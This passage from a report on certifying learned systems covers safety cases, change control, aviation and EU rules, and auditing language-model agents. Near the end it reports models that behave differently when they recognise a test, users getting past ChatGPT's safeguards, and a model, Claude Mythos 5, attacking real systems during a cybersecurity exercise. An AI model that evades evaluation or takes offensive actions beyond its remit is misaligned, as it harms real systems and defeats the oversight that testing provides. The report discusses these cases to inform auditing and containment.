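Suppose the engineers split G3 into daytime encounters, which make up 90% of the total, and dusk encounters. If the assessor is 99% confident in the daytime claim and 80% confident in the dusk claim, the weighted average is 97.1%. Multiplying the two confidences would give 79.2%. If two sub-claims instead address the same concern in different ways, such as testing and code analysis, confidence in the parent can be higher than in either one. Confidence in a side-claim always multiplies the result, so if confidence in the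 hazard list is 0.01%, confidence in safety would be 0.009%.

An average can still hide a weak sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors must first judge whether the argument is sound, and that a sub-claim nobody believes would fail at that stage. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on an earlier yes-or-no judgement. One assessor may accept the dusk claim at 80%, while another rejects the whole case. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an AI example and found that practitioners had to set the thresholds for acceptance themselves.

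The scores are more useful for comparing parts of an argument than for approving a system. In the example, they show that further testing at dusk would help more than further daytime flights. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the scores this way, and also to compare cheaper and more expensive arguments for the same system.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

An assurance case can also be detailed, expensive and wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to Haddon-Cave's official review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the *London Review of Books*.

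The Haddon-Cave review found that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. In extracts published in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the case therefore treated it as paperwork and relied on the aircraft's good operating record instead of looking for faults that had not yet shown up.

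Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines how regulators use them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the criticism and lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, among the main problems. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a critic argued that reviewers have the same bias and that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better.

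Peter Ladkin, replying in the same discussion (2014), asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, reviewers in civil aviation do not suffer badly from it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

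The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but weak evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the review as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a "culture of paper safety", but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

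Prescriptive rules are also less of an alternative for learned systems, because regulators have little experience on which to base them. A more practical remedy is to make the search for objections part of the work, as Assurance 2.0 does. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the best way to find and manage defeaters still needs evaluation. If the drone's designers write all the objections, they may choose ones they can answer. An operator could reduce this risk by paying outsiders for each objection they find that turns out to be right.

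### Following a change through the case

Suppose the maker retrains the drone's steering network. The case can be brought up to date in five steps.

1. Identify what changed. The hash of the weights is new, while the camera, its software, the specification and the ODD are the same.
2. Trace the evidence that depended on it. The proof certificate, the rounding bounds and the record of clean flights all concern the old weights. The camera measurements depend on them only slightly.
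3. Mark that evidence as stale. The certificate and the rounding bounds no longer apply, and the camera measurements are uncertain. G2 and G3 lose their support, and so does G1.
4. Redo the evidence, starting with the cheapest. The engineers rerun the proof first, because if it fails, they can save the cost of test flights. They then recalculate the rounding bounds and measure the camera's errors in a few hundred new encounters.
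5. Decide whether approval still stands. The new evidence must support G1, and the approval must allow the maker to install a retrained network without asking again.

The diagram's structure helps with the second step. When a solution becomes stale, it affects the goals above it that it supports. A change to a context or assumption affects everything below it, because SCSC treats each as applying to the entire argument beneath it. A new camera may therefore affect one branch, while a new ODD can affect every branch.

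Tracing is harder in practice. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors. The survey also found that methods for analysing changes tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers may repeat work that was still valid. Underestimating the effects of a change is more dangerous, because it leaves outdated evidence in the case.

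The table compares retraining with three other changes.

| Change | How the operator learns of it | Evidence that becomes stale | Evidence that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained steering network | New hash of the weights | Proof, rounding bounds, clean flight record | Camera measurements |
| New operating domain | New flight plans or customers | Camera measurements, flight record, possibly A1 | Proof, for inputs it already covered |
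| Library update | New hash of the program, same weights | Rounding bounds, earlier test outputs | Proof about the formula |
| Drift with no change to the drone | Monitoring only | Camera measurements, recent flight record | Proof, hashes, rounding bounds |

If a new operating domain makes an assumption false, repeating the tests cannot restore the top claim. Suppose the operator moves from an inland region, where aircraft approach at up to 40 metres per second, to a coast where they approach at up to 60. If the drone's turn takes 4 seconds to stop the approach, then inland an aircraft first 300 metres away comes no closer than 140 metres, but on the coast it can come as close as 60 metres, which makes A1 false. The drone could still come too close even if the network passes a new proof and the camera passes a new test. The engineers have to change the specification before they redo the evidence.

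Updating a mathematics library may change a network's outputs even though the weights stay the same, because the new version may add numbers in a different order. The camera software probably uses the same library, so the engineers can rerun the 10,000 stored encounters through the updated software and compare the errors. For the steering network, they can compare the old and new decisions on all 36 million combinations of rounded inputs, which takes an hour at 10,000 runs a second. The rounding bounds still apply if they allow for any order of addition and the new library follows the rounding rules used to derive them.

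Drift leaves no change record, so the operator may learn of it from a rising error rate or an alarm from a betting test, and the alarm comes some time after the change. If the alarm sounds in October and the errors began to grow in August, the flights since August cannot support the old claim. The operator should therefore mark evidence as uncertain if it was collected after the last date on which the errors were demonstrably normal. During the investigation, the drone may have to stay on the ground or fly only in conditions that the evidence still covers.

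### What proof reuse can save

Verifiers can sometimes reuse part of an old proof. In the earlier two-input network, *y* is the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ and must not exceed 1.5. Suppose a verifier has already shown that the limit holds whenever *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both at most 0.75. Researchers call such a stored result a template.

If a new question concerns inputs between 0 and 0.7, simple ranges show that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are at most 0.7. These ranges fall inside the template, so the verifier can stop without analysing the rest of the network. If the inputs go up to 1, the ranges also go up to 1, so the template does not apply and the time spent checking it is wasted.

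Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the share of questions to which templates apply varies widely, and that in some cases reuse is very unlikely to save any time. Their tool, FastCert, chooses where in the network to place templates and omits them if they are unlikely to help. On average it was 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method, a modest gain that a certifier could not count on for a particular network.

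These results concern different questions about networks, but retraining also changes a network's weights. A template is still valid if retraining changes only the layers before it, but may be false if the later layers change. For example, if the output becomes 1.1*h*₁ + *h*₂, then *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 0.75 gives 1.575, which is over the limit.

Sometimes the old proof leaves enough margin to cover the change in output. It showed that *y* never exceeds 1, which is 0.5 below the limit. Since *h*₁ is at most 1, the new formula adds at most 0.1, so the output cannot exceed 1.1. Engineers can use this argument for any retrained network if they can prove that its output stays close enough to the old network's output. After heavy retraining, the difference is usually too large or too hard to bound.

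Extending the ODD can be easier. If the old proof covers closing speeds up to 40 metres per second and the new ODD goes up to 60, the engineers only have to prove the property for speeds between 40 and 60. This works only if the network and the property stay the same. On the coast both would have to change, because the drone has to turn earlier.

For a network as small as the drone's, running the whole proof again is probably simpler than reusing the old one. The annual verification contest allows less than two minutes for each of its similarly small collision-avoidance problems. Reuse would save more on large networks, but engineers often have no existing proof for those.

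### Automatic updates to the argument

A dynamic assurance case connects claims to measurements from the running system. Asaadi and colleagues developed their measure of an aircraft's taxiing performance for such a case. If the aircraft became less likely to stay near the centre line, confidence in the claim would fall, and the aircraft could switch to another configuration.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, proposes a framework for updating the assurance argument from design through operation and later changes. The example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. It slows down at a warning level and stops at a critical level. The researchers carried out only the design stage, and the runtime and maintenance stages are still plans. The example contains no learned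 component.

The robot's design was checked with two kinds of model. The first, written in RoboChart, describes the robot's controllers as state machines, and a tool called FDR4 checks every sequence of events that the model allows. One requirement is that each radiation reading leads to the correct speed command. For the safety controller, FDR4 explored 209 states and found that the controller could never get stuck. The second kind of model is probabilistic. A tool called PRISM uses it to calculate, for example, how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone, given an assumed chance of error at each step.

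A plug-in then turns the PRISM results into a GSN argument. Whenever an engineer saves the properties file, the plug-in reruns PRISM and writes a new argument. Each property becomes a sub-goal, with its formula as context and its result as evidence. This avoids copying errors and keeps the argument in line with the latest results. Engineers still have to manually link the FDR4 results and add the labels that later stages would use.

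The plug-in cannot check whether a formula matches its description. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's cautious mode, but the formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level. The robot could ignore one warning and still satisfy the formula by being in cautious mode during a later one. The FDR4 check on speed commands covers part of this gap, but someone has to notice the gap to know the check is needed.

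In the planned runtime stage, monitors would reopen a goal when an assumption fails or when its confidence score drops below a threshold, such as 95%. After a change, the framework would classify each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then decide what to redo first, based on how critical each goal is and how much its evidence costs. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend keeping specifications under version control, so that they change with the model, its data and its operating domain. Neither paper tests whether this kind of process would catch important changes.

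In a September 2026 study, Lupo and colleagues measured how fast their evidence checker could recalculate verdicts for a release gate, a point in software development where a program decides whether new code may go ahead. They allowed 5 seconds for each update. For a single gate, recalculating after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds in three trials. For 1,000 gates, one process took at most 1.62 seconds in 30 repetitions, and eight parallel processes took at most 0.32 seconds.

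Under a stricter policy, the program also changed its verdict from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" on the same evidence, as intended. The 1,000 gates were copies that used one set of evidence on one computer, so the results do not show how the program would perform across a company's real systems.

The recalculation times also exclude the work of collecting new evidence, so after the model changes, the verdict stays "inconclusive" until someone has run the new model. For the drone, new test flights would still take weeks. Fast recalculation therefore helps mainly to mark evidence as stale.

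### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States can get some changes approved before they make them. A law of December 2022 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The agency's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess
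- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination

The maker can release a later change without a new application if the change fits the plan, passes the tests and leaves the device's intended use the same. In effect, the maker writes most of the five steps before the change happens, and the FDA decides in advance which results will be good enough.

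An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the 2022 law, and the agency's January 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software highlights the maker's use of a predetermined change control plan.

A similar plan for the drone could let the maker retrain the steering network if a trusted checker accepts a new proof certificate. This would be an unusually clear test, because the maker could not influence the result by choosing easy test cases. For the camera software, the plan would need a new set of recorded encounters for each update. If the maker reused the same recordings, it might gradually select versions that do better on those recordings but not elsewhere.

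The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system already on the market undergoes a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

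The Act leaves drones largely to aviation law, so a program that ranks job applicants is a better example. Monthly retraining needs no new assessment if the provider planned and documented it within stated limits on performance. The provider changes the program's intended purpose if it starts offering it for decisions about dismissals. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

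The FDA reviews a change plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including programs that rank job applicants, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The plan that exempts later changes from a new assessment may therefore have had no review outside the company.

Drift does not trigger either rule, because both apply to changes somebody makes to the product. If low autumn sun doubled the drone's distance errors, G3 could become false while every hash still matched the approved version. The approval would formally remain in force until monitoring revealed the problem and somebody acted on it.

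## What certification rules accept as evidence

A certifier can accept only evidence that the applicable rules recognise. The drone's proof certificate could replace some of the tests that aviation rules normally require. Under the EU's AI Act, a similar certificate for a program that ranks job applicants would not satisfy any specific requirement. In a safety case for a self-driving car, such a certificate would be one piece of evidence among many. Under some rules a public authority or test house examines the evidence, and under others only the company that made the product does.

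### Proof in conventional aircraft software

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for developing aircraft software. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept these objectives. The standard assigns each program a level based on the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A level A program must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work. A level D program must meet 26. The regulator, or an engineer it has authorised, then audits the maker's records.

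Most of the evidence comes from tests based on the requirements. Developers also measure how much of the code those tests run, because code that no test runs may not implement any requirement. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "turn if the aircraft is closer than 300 metres and approaching", three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true.

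This measure is almost useless for a neural network. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, that full coverage is too easy to reach. The program consists largely of loops that multiply and add, so a few inputs can run every line, regardless of how the weights make the network behave.

The DO-333 supplement lets applicants replace many reviews and tests with formal proofs. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Code coverage measures tests, so an applicant who relies on proofs must instead show that the proofs cover every requirement, the set of requirements is complete, outputs depend on inputs only as intended, and no code lacks a requirement. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before the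 supplement existed.

Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still required. A proof about source code counts for the machine code only if the applicant shows that compilation preserves the proved property. The certificate for the drone's steering network concerns a formula over the real numbers, so under these rules it would be weak evidence without the rounding bounds and the hash comparison.

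The rules for tools favour proof certificates. A tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. If a small checker confirms every proof, the maker could qualify the checker instead of the much larger verifier. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may need no qualification if someone verifies their output fully and independently.

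Operating records and uncertainty measures receive less credit. An applicant may ask for some credit for a program's service history if the maker controlled its versions, users reliably reported problems and the old operating conditions resemble the new ones. DO-178C gives no guidance on estimating a program's failure probability, because its drafters did not think the available methods gave trustworthy results. The binomial and Bayesian calculations for the drone would therefore receive no standard credit under DO-178C.

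### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They refine the requirements down the left side until they reach the code, then test up the right side, from single functions to the whole system. EASA's learning assurance adds a second V to form a W. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a study with the company Daedalean, credits the W to an earlier joint project.

In the first half of the W-shaped process, engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second half, they convert the trained model into a program for the target hardware and verify that program. Finally, they check the verification itself, including whether the test data covered the whole operational design domain (ODD). The process therefore produces separate evidence for the trained model and for the program that runs on the hardware.

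EASA's 2024 concept paper gives formal proof its strongest role in showing that conversion has not damaged the model's properties. EASA expects specific methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary for this. It calls formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but limited for the time being to local checks around single inputs. Applicants must also assess differences between the training computer and the target, including their mathematical libraries, unless they verify all the model's properties on the target itself. Existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of GPUs, one of which is that they may not process data in a fixed order.

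Uncertainty measures are compulsory, because the applicant must state quantified bounds on performance with new data and check them on the test set. For large networks, EASA mentions bounds calculated from a large separate test set as an interim solution. If engineers retrain the model because of poor test results, they may need a new independent test set.

The tests must also cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the drone's ODD has six parameters, such as light, rain and closing speed, each divided into five bands. There are 15 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations of bands each, or 375 in total, compared with 15,625 combinations for all six parameters. A fault that appears only at dusk, in rain and at high closing speed involves three parameters, so a test set could cover every pair and still miss it.

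Logging is a design requirement. The specification of a learned component must include monitoring of its operational design domain (ODD) and performance, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and data recording. The records are used for the continuing safety assessment, the maker's own monitoring and accident investigations. This is more than DO-178C requires, but a good operating record does not replace the work required before approval.

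None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the concept paper as non-definitive guidance, although the agency can apply it to individual projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through aviation law. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

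EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The document also covers symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules instead of learned weights. EASA describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan.

A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is still writing the industry standard meant to supply the detail, ED-324/ARP6983. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning have a target date of June 2027. After publication, the authorities must still recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted route to approval.

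### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined what formal methods could contribute in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. Their example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from a series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground.

Collins also submitted this kind of estimator to the annual verification contest. Ladner and colleagues describe three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The contest includes three kinds of property for them:

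- Robustness, called stability in the aviation documents: if between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
- "If-then" rules: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

For a test input *x*₀, a stability property has the form

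|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ ε, for every *x* within the permitted distance of *x*₀

The requirement covers every input the estimator may receive, which is more than the available tools can verify. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore replaced it with local properties around the points of a test set. They computed guaranteed bounds and searched for counterexamples by simulation. They left for later work the question of how well the local properties represent the global requirement.

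As with the local robustness proofs for images, the share of points with a proof is an ordinary test result. If a tool proves stability around 980 of 1,000 independent test points, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that stability would remain unproved around at most 2.9% of similar points. The proofs also hold only within the contest's limits. If only 16 of 800 inputs can change, 98% of the readings stay fixed, so the proof would not cover a fault that shifted them all.

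The study concluded that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives. EASA reports that the tools must scale better before they can handle high-dimensional models. The report recommends no particular tool.

The project is good evidence that the methods work on a realistic industrial network, but weak evidence about harder cases. Collins supplied the example, and the networks are small. Cofer says the project's goals include proposing formal methods as a means of compliance and establishing Collins as a leader in the field. EASA's 2024 concept paper gave such methods a role but did not make them a general requirement.

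Verification has also exposed a fault of the kind certifiers worry about. Cofer describes work with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier Marabou showed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

Cofer proposes two ways to start certifying learned software. If a failure would have only minor effects, makers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. If the network has a few numerical inputs with known ranges, makers could seek approval even at level A, using proofs, mathematical reasoning or very dense tests to rule out unintended behaviour. The drone's steering network fits the second case, but its camera software fits neither, because its input is an image and an error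 could lead to a collision.

### The AI Act's duties on logs and accuracy

The AI Act gives logs a larger role than aviation rules do. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

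The provider of a program that ranks job applicants has to work out what to record. The article does not require each entry to include the model's version, input or confidence, and an auditor would need all three to test a claim about accuracy.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the documentation may show how the provider tested the system, but the log of that applicant's ranking may have been deleted.

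Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article sets no threshold and does not require a confidence bound. A provider could report the same "95% accurate" after 95 correct answers in 100 independent cases or 95,000 in 100,000. With 95% confidence, the smaller test supports an accuracy of at least about 90% and the larger one at least 94.9%.

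None of these articles mentions formal proof. A provider may include one in the technical documentation, but it would not replace any other duty.

Article 43 determines who checks the evidence before sale. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The provider confirms that its quality management system, documentation and development process meet the requirements, then signs a declaration. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence at that stage, although authorities can demand the documents and logs later. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows existing product law, which often involves an independent body.

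Article 72 comes closest to lifecycle assurance. It requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to evaluate whether it still complies. Users supply part of this data, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article specifies a test for drift or a maximum time for detecting it. Some tests detect a change much sooner than others, so two providers could both monitor their systems and discover the same fault months apart.

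### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) recorded the adoption of an "omnibus" law that postpones them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety law. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure endangers nobody.

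The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists their status as of 10 July. The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August, and the draft on risk management until 30 July. The standard on quality management had passed its final vote and was due to be published during the summer. A planned second part of prEN 18229, on accuracy and robustness, was not on the list.

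A draft has no special legal force. After the comments, the standards bodies revise the text and usually vote again. After they publish the standard, the European Commission still has to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

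The presumption determines who has to prove what. If the job-ranking program kept its logs exactly as the final standard prescribes, an authority would have to presume that the provider had met its duty to keep logs. It would not have to presume that the rankings were accurate, because a logging standard does not cover accuracy. Nor would it have to accept that an old version's logs described the current one. An authority that finds missing entries can rebut the presumption. A provider that ignores the standard may still be able to demonstrate compliance by other means.

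For biometric systems, finished harmonised standards can reduce outside scrutiny as well as clarify requirements. A provider that applies these standards in full can choose to assess its own system. If the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't applied them in full, Article 43 generally requires an independent body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation.

### Safety cases for automated vehicles

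The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common rules for vehicles. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems for the forum to vote on in June. Under the governing treaty, a new regulation takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. A text adopted in June therefore could not be in force in early December 2026. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

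The draft combines four kinds of examination:

1. An audit of the maker's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, controls changes and handles incidents.
2. An assessment of the safety case, in which the maker argues that the system is free of unreasonable risk.
3. Tests on tracks and public roads, together with checks on whether the maker's simulations are credible.
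4. Monitoring and reporting in service, so that real incidents can confirm or contradict the safety case.

National approval authorities make the decision, usually with help from test houses they have designated. They cannot repeat millions of kilometres of driving, so their own tests mostly sample the claims in the safety case. The maker may support those claims with proofs and uncertainty measures, but the draft does not require a formal proof.

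Rules already in force show how such evidence works in more detail. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since January 2021. One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. If the movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as the other vehicle enters the lane, is greater than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

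Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds. A test house can measure this on a track without judging any argument. But the rule applies only to vehicles that cut in, and passing the test at a few speeds does not establish that the car will comply at every speed.

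The same regulation requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators must be able to identify the software version present at each event. This record can show whether the car or the driver was in control. It does not have to contain the camera images or the planned path, so it may not show why the system failed to react.

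The EU also has rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which suggest an indicative limit of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. Supporting that limit at 95% confidence from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. The safety case must therefore rely mainly on other evidence before the first sale.

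### How the regimes compare

| | DO-178C and DO-333 | EASA's 2024 concept paper | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UNECE draft on automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Permitted in place of many tests | Promising for robustness, expected for checking conversion | Not mentioned | Permitted in the safety case |
| Logs | Limited credit for service history | Recording and monitoring required | Required, normally for at least six months | Monitoring and reports required |
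| Uncertainty measures | No guidance on software failure rates | Bounds on performance required | Accuracy figures required, confidence bounds not | Permitted in the safety case |
| Who checks before approval | Maker, then aviation authority | Maker, then aviation authority | Often only the provider | Approval authority and test house |
| Position in early December 2026 | In use | Not binding, successor in preparation | Duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not in force |

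The first two columns would apply to the drone's maker. For the steering network, the maker could offer the proof certificate, the rounding bounds and tests on the drone's own computer. For the camera software, it would have to rely on data quality, error measurements and monitoring. Even 10,000 recorded encounters might not be enough, because the concept paper sets no general number of test cases that would be sufficient.

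### Prescribed methods or adequate arguments

Regulators and researchers disagree on whether rules should name the methods that makers must use. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives for learned components but offers no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. The maker therefore risks an assessor rejecting months of work. NASA (2024) was more specific, identifying the evidence that learned aircraft components need but not how much of it is sufficient.

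An alternative called Overarching Properties replaces long lists of objectives with three properties. The specified behaviour must be what people actually need, the system must behave as specified under foreseeable conditions, and anything in the system beyond the specification must not cause unacceptable harm. The applicant may use any adequate argument to show that the system has these properties. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* applies this approach to neural networks at the most critical assurance level, but describes the approach as needing further work to become robust and practical.

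Prescribed methods make evidence from different makers comparable. They also let an authority with few AI specialists check whether a company ran the right test, whereas only an expert may be able to find the weakest step in a free-form argument. Several parties handled the Nimrod safety case before the accident. EASA asks other authorities what expertise and access they need, and which evidence requires independent assessment.

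A rule that prescribes a method can keep requiring it where it no longer serves its purpose, as when makers apply code coverage to neural networks. The rule can also depend on a judgement about technology that later becomes outdated. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) called formal verifiers slow, limited to small networks and unable to scale to real aerospace models, and favoured statistical black-box testing. By 2026 the verification contest included small transformers and much larger image classifiers. A rule that had excluded proofs in 2023 would already look too restrictive, although makers still couldn't meet one that required them for camera software.

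Experts also disagree about what evidence is adequate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is necessary, and that assurance requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design, which conflicts with the black-box approach. If the rules accept any adequate argument, each assessor has to decide which view is right, and two assessors may reach opposite decisions about similar products. A committee can avoid this inconsistency by prescribing one method, but it may choose the wrong one, and everyone would then have to follow it.

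DO-333 offers a workable compromise because it prescribes no tool but sets conditions that every proof must meet. Rules for uncertainty measures could similarly let applicants choose their method but require them to report the number of independent test cases, the confidence level, the test conditions and the version tested. A provider that declared its job-ranking program "95% accurate" would then have to disclose whether the figure came from 100 cases or 100,000.

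## Auditing general-purpose models and agents

The drone's steering network takes a few numbers as input and must satisfy one rule. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, takes almost any text, and people use it for tasks its developers never listed. An agent is such a model with tools that let it run programs, send messages or spend money over many steps. Auditors of these systems can still use proofs, logs and uncertainty measures, but each covers much less.

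### Where the methods for small networks stop

A formal proof needs a condition that a program can check. "The model does no harm" is not such a condition, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the answer often depends on facts outside the text. For example, whether instructions for opening a lock without a key are harmful can depend on whether the reader is a locked-out tenant or a burglar.

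A proof also needs a stated set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and nobody has a formula that picks out the prompts that contain a particular kind of request. The models are also far too large for current verifiers. The 32-billion-parameter model in Solberg's experiments is more than 200 times the size of the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification contest, and about 420,000 times that of the largest network in its benchmark for vision transformers.

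A model that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million will give about 100 a day if it holds 100 million conversations a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about 3 million conversations that resemble real use, with no dangerous answers. Some users search for wordings that make a model misbehave, and a random sample of ordinary conversations does not represent them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release but whose safety precautions users got past within a day.

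A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real, recognises 95% of tests, and never misbehaves in those it recognises. It then has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a fault. If it recognised none of them, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

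Auditors can check whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour by changing only how real the test appears. Anthropic did this after one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so the belief that it was only in a test does not fully explain its behaviour in this case.

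### What can still be proved

Engineers can often get a proof by moving the claim from the model to the software around it. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to a total of €5,000 a day. The agent has no access to the bank and can only send requests to a small payment program, which keeps track of the total already paid that day, *s*. The program carries out a request for an amount *r* only if the recipient is on an approved list and

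*r* > 0 and *s* + *r* ≤ 5,000

The total starts each day at 0, and no accepted request can raise it above 5,000. The limit therefore holds for every sequence of requests, whichever model produces them, so the company could replace the model without repeating the proof.

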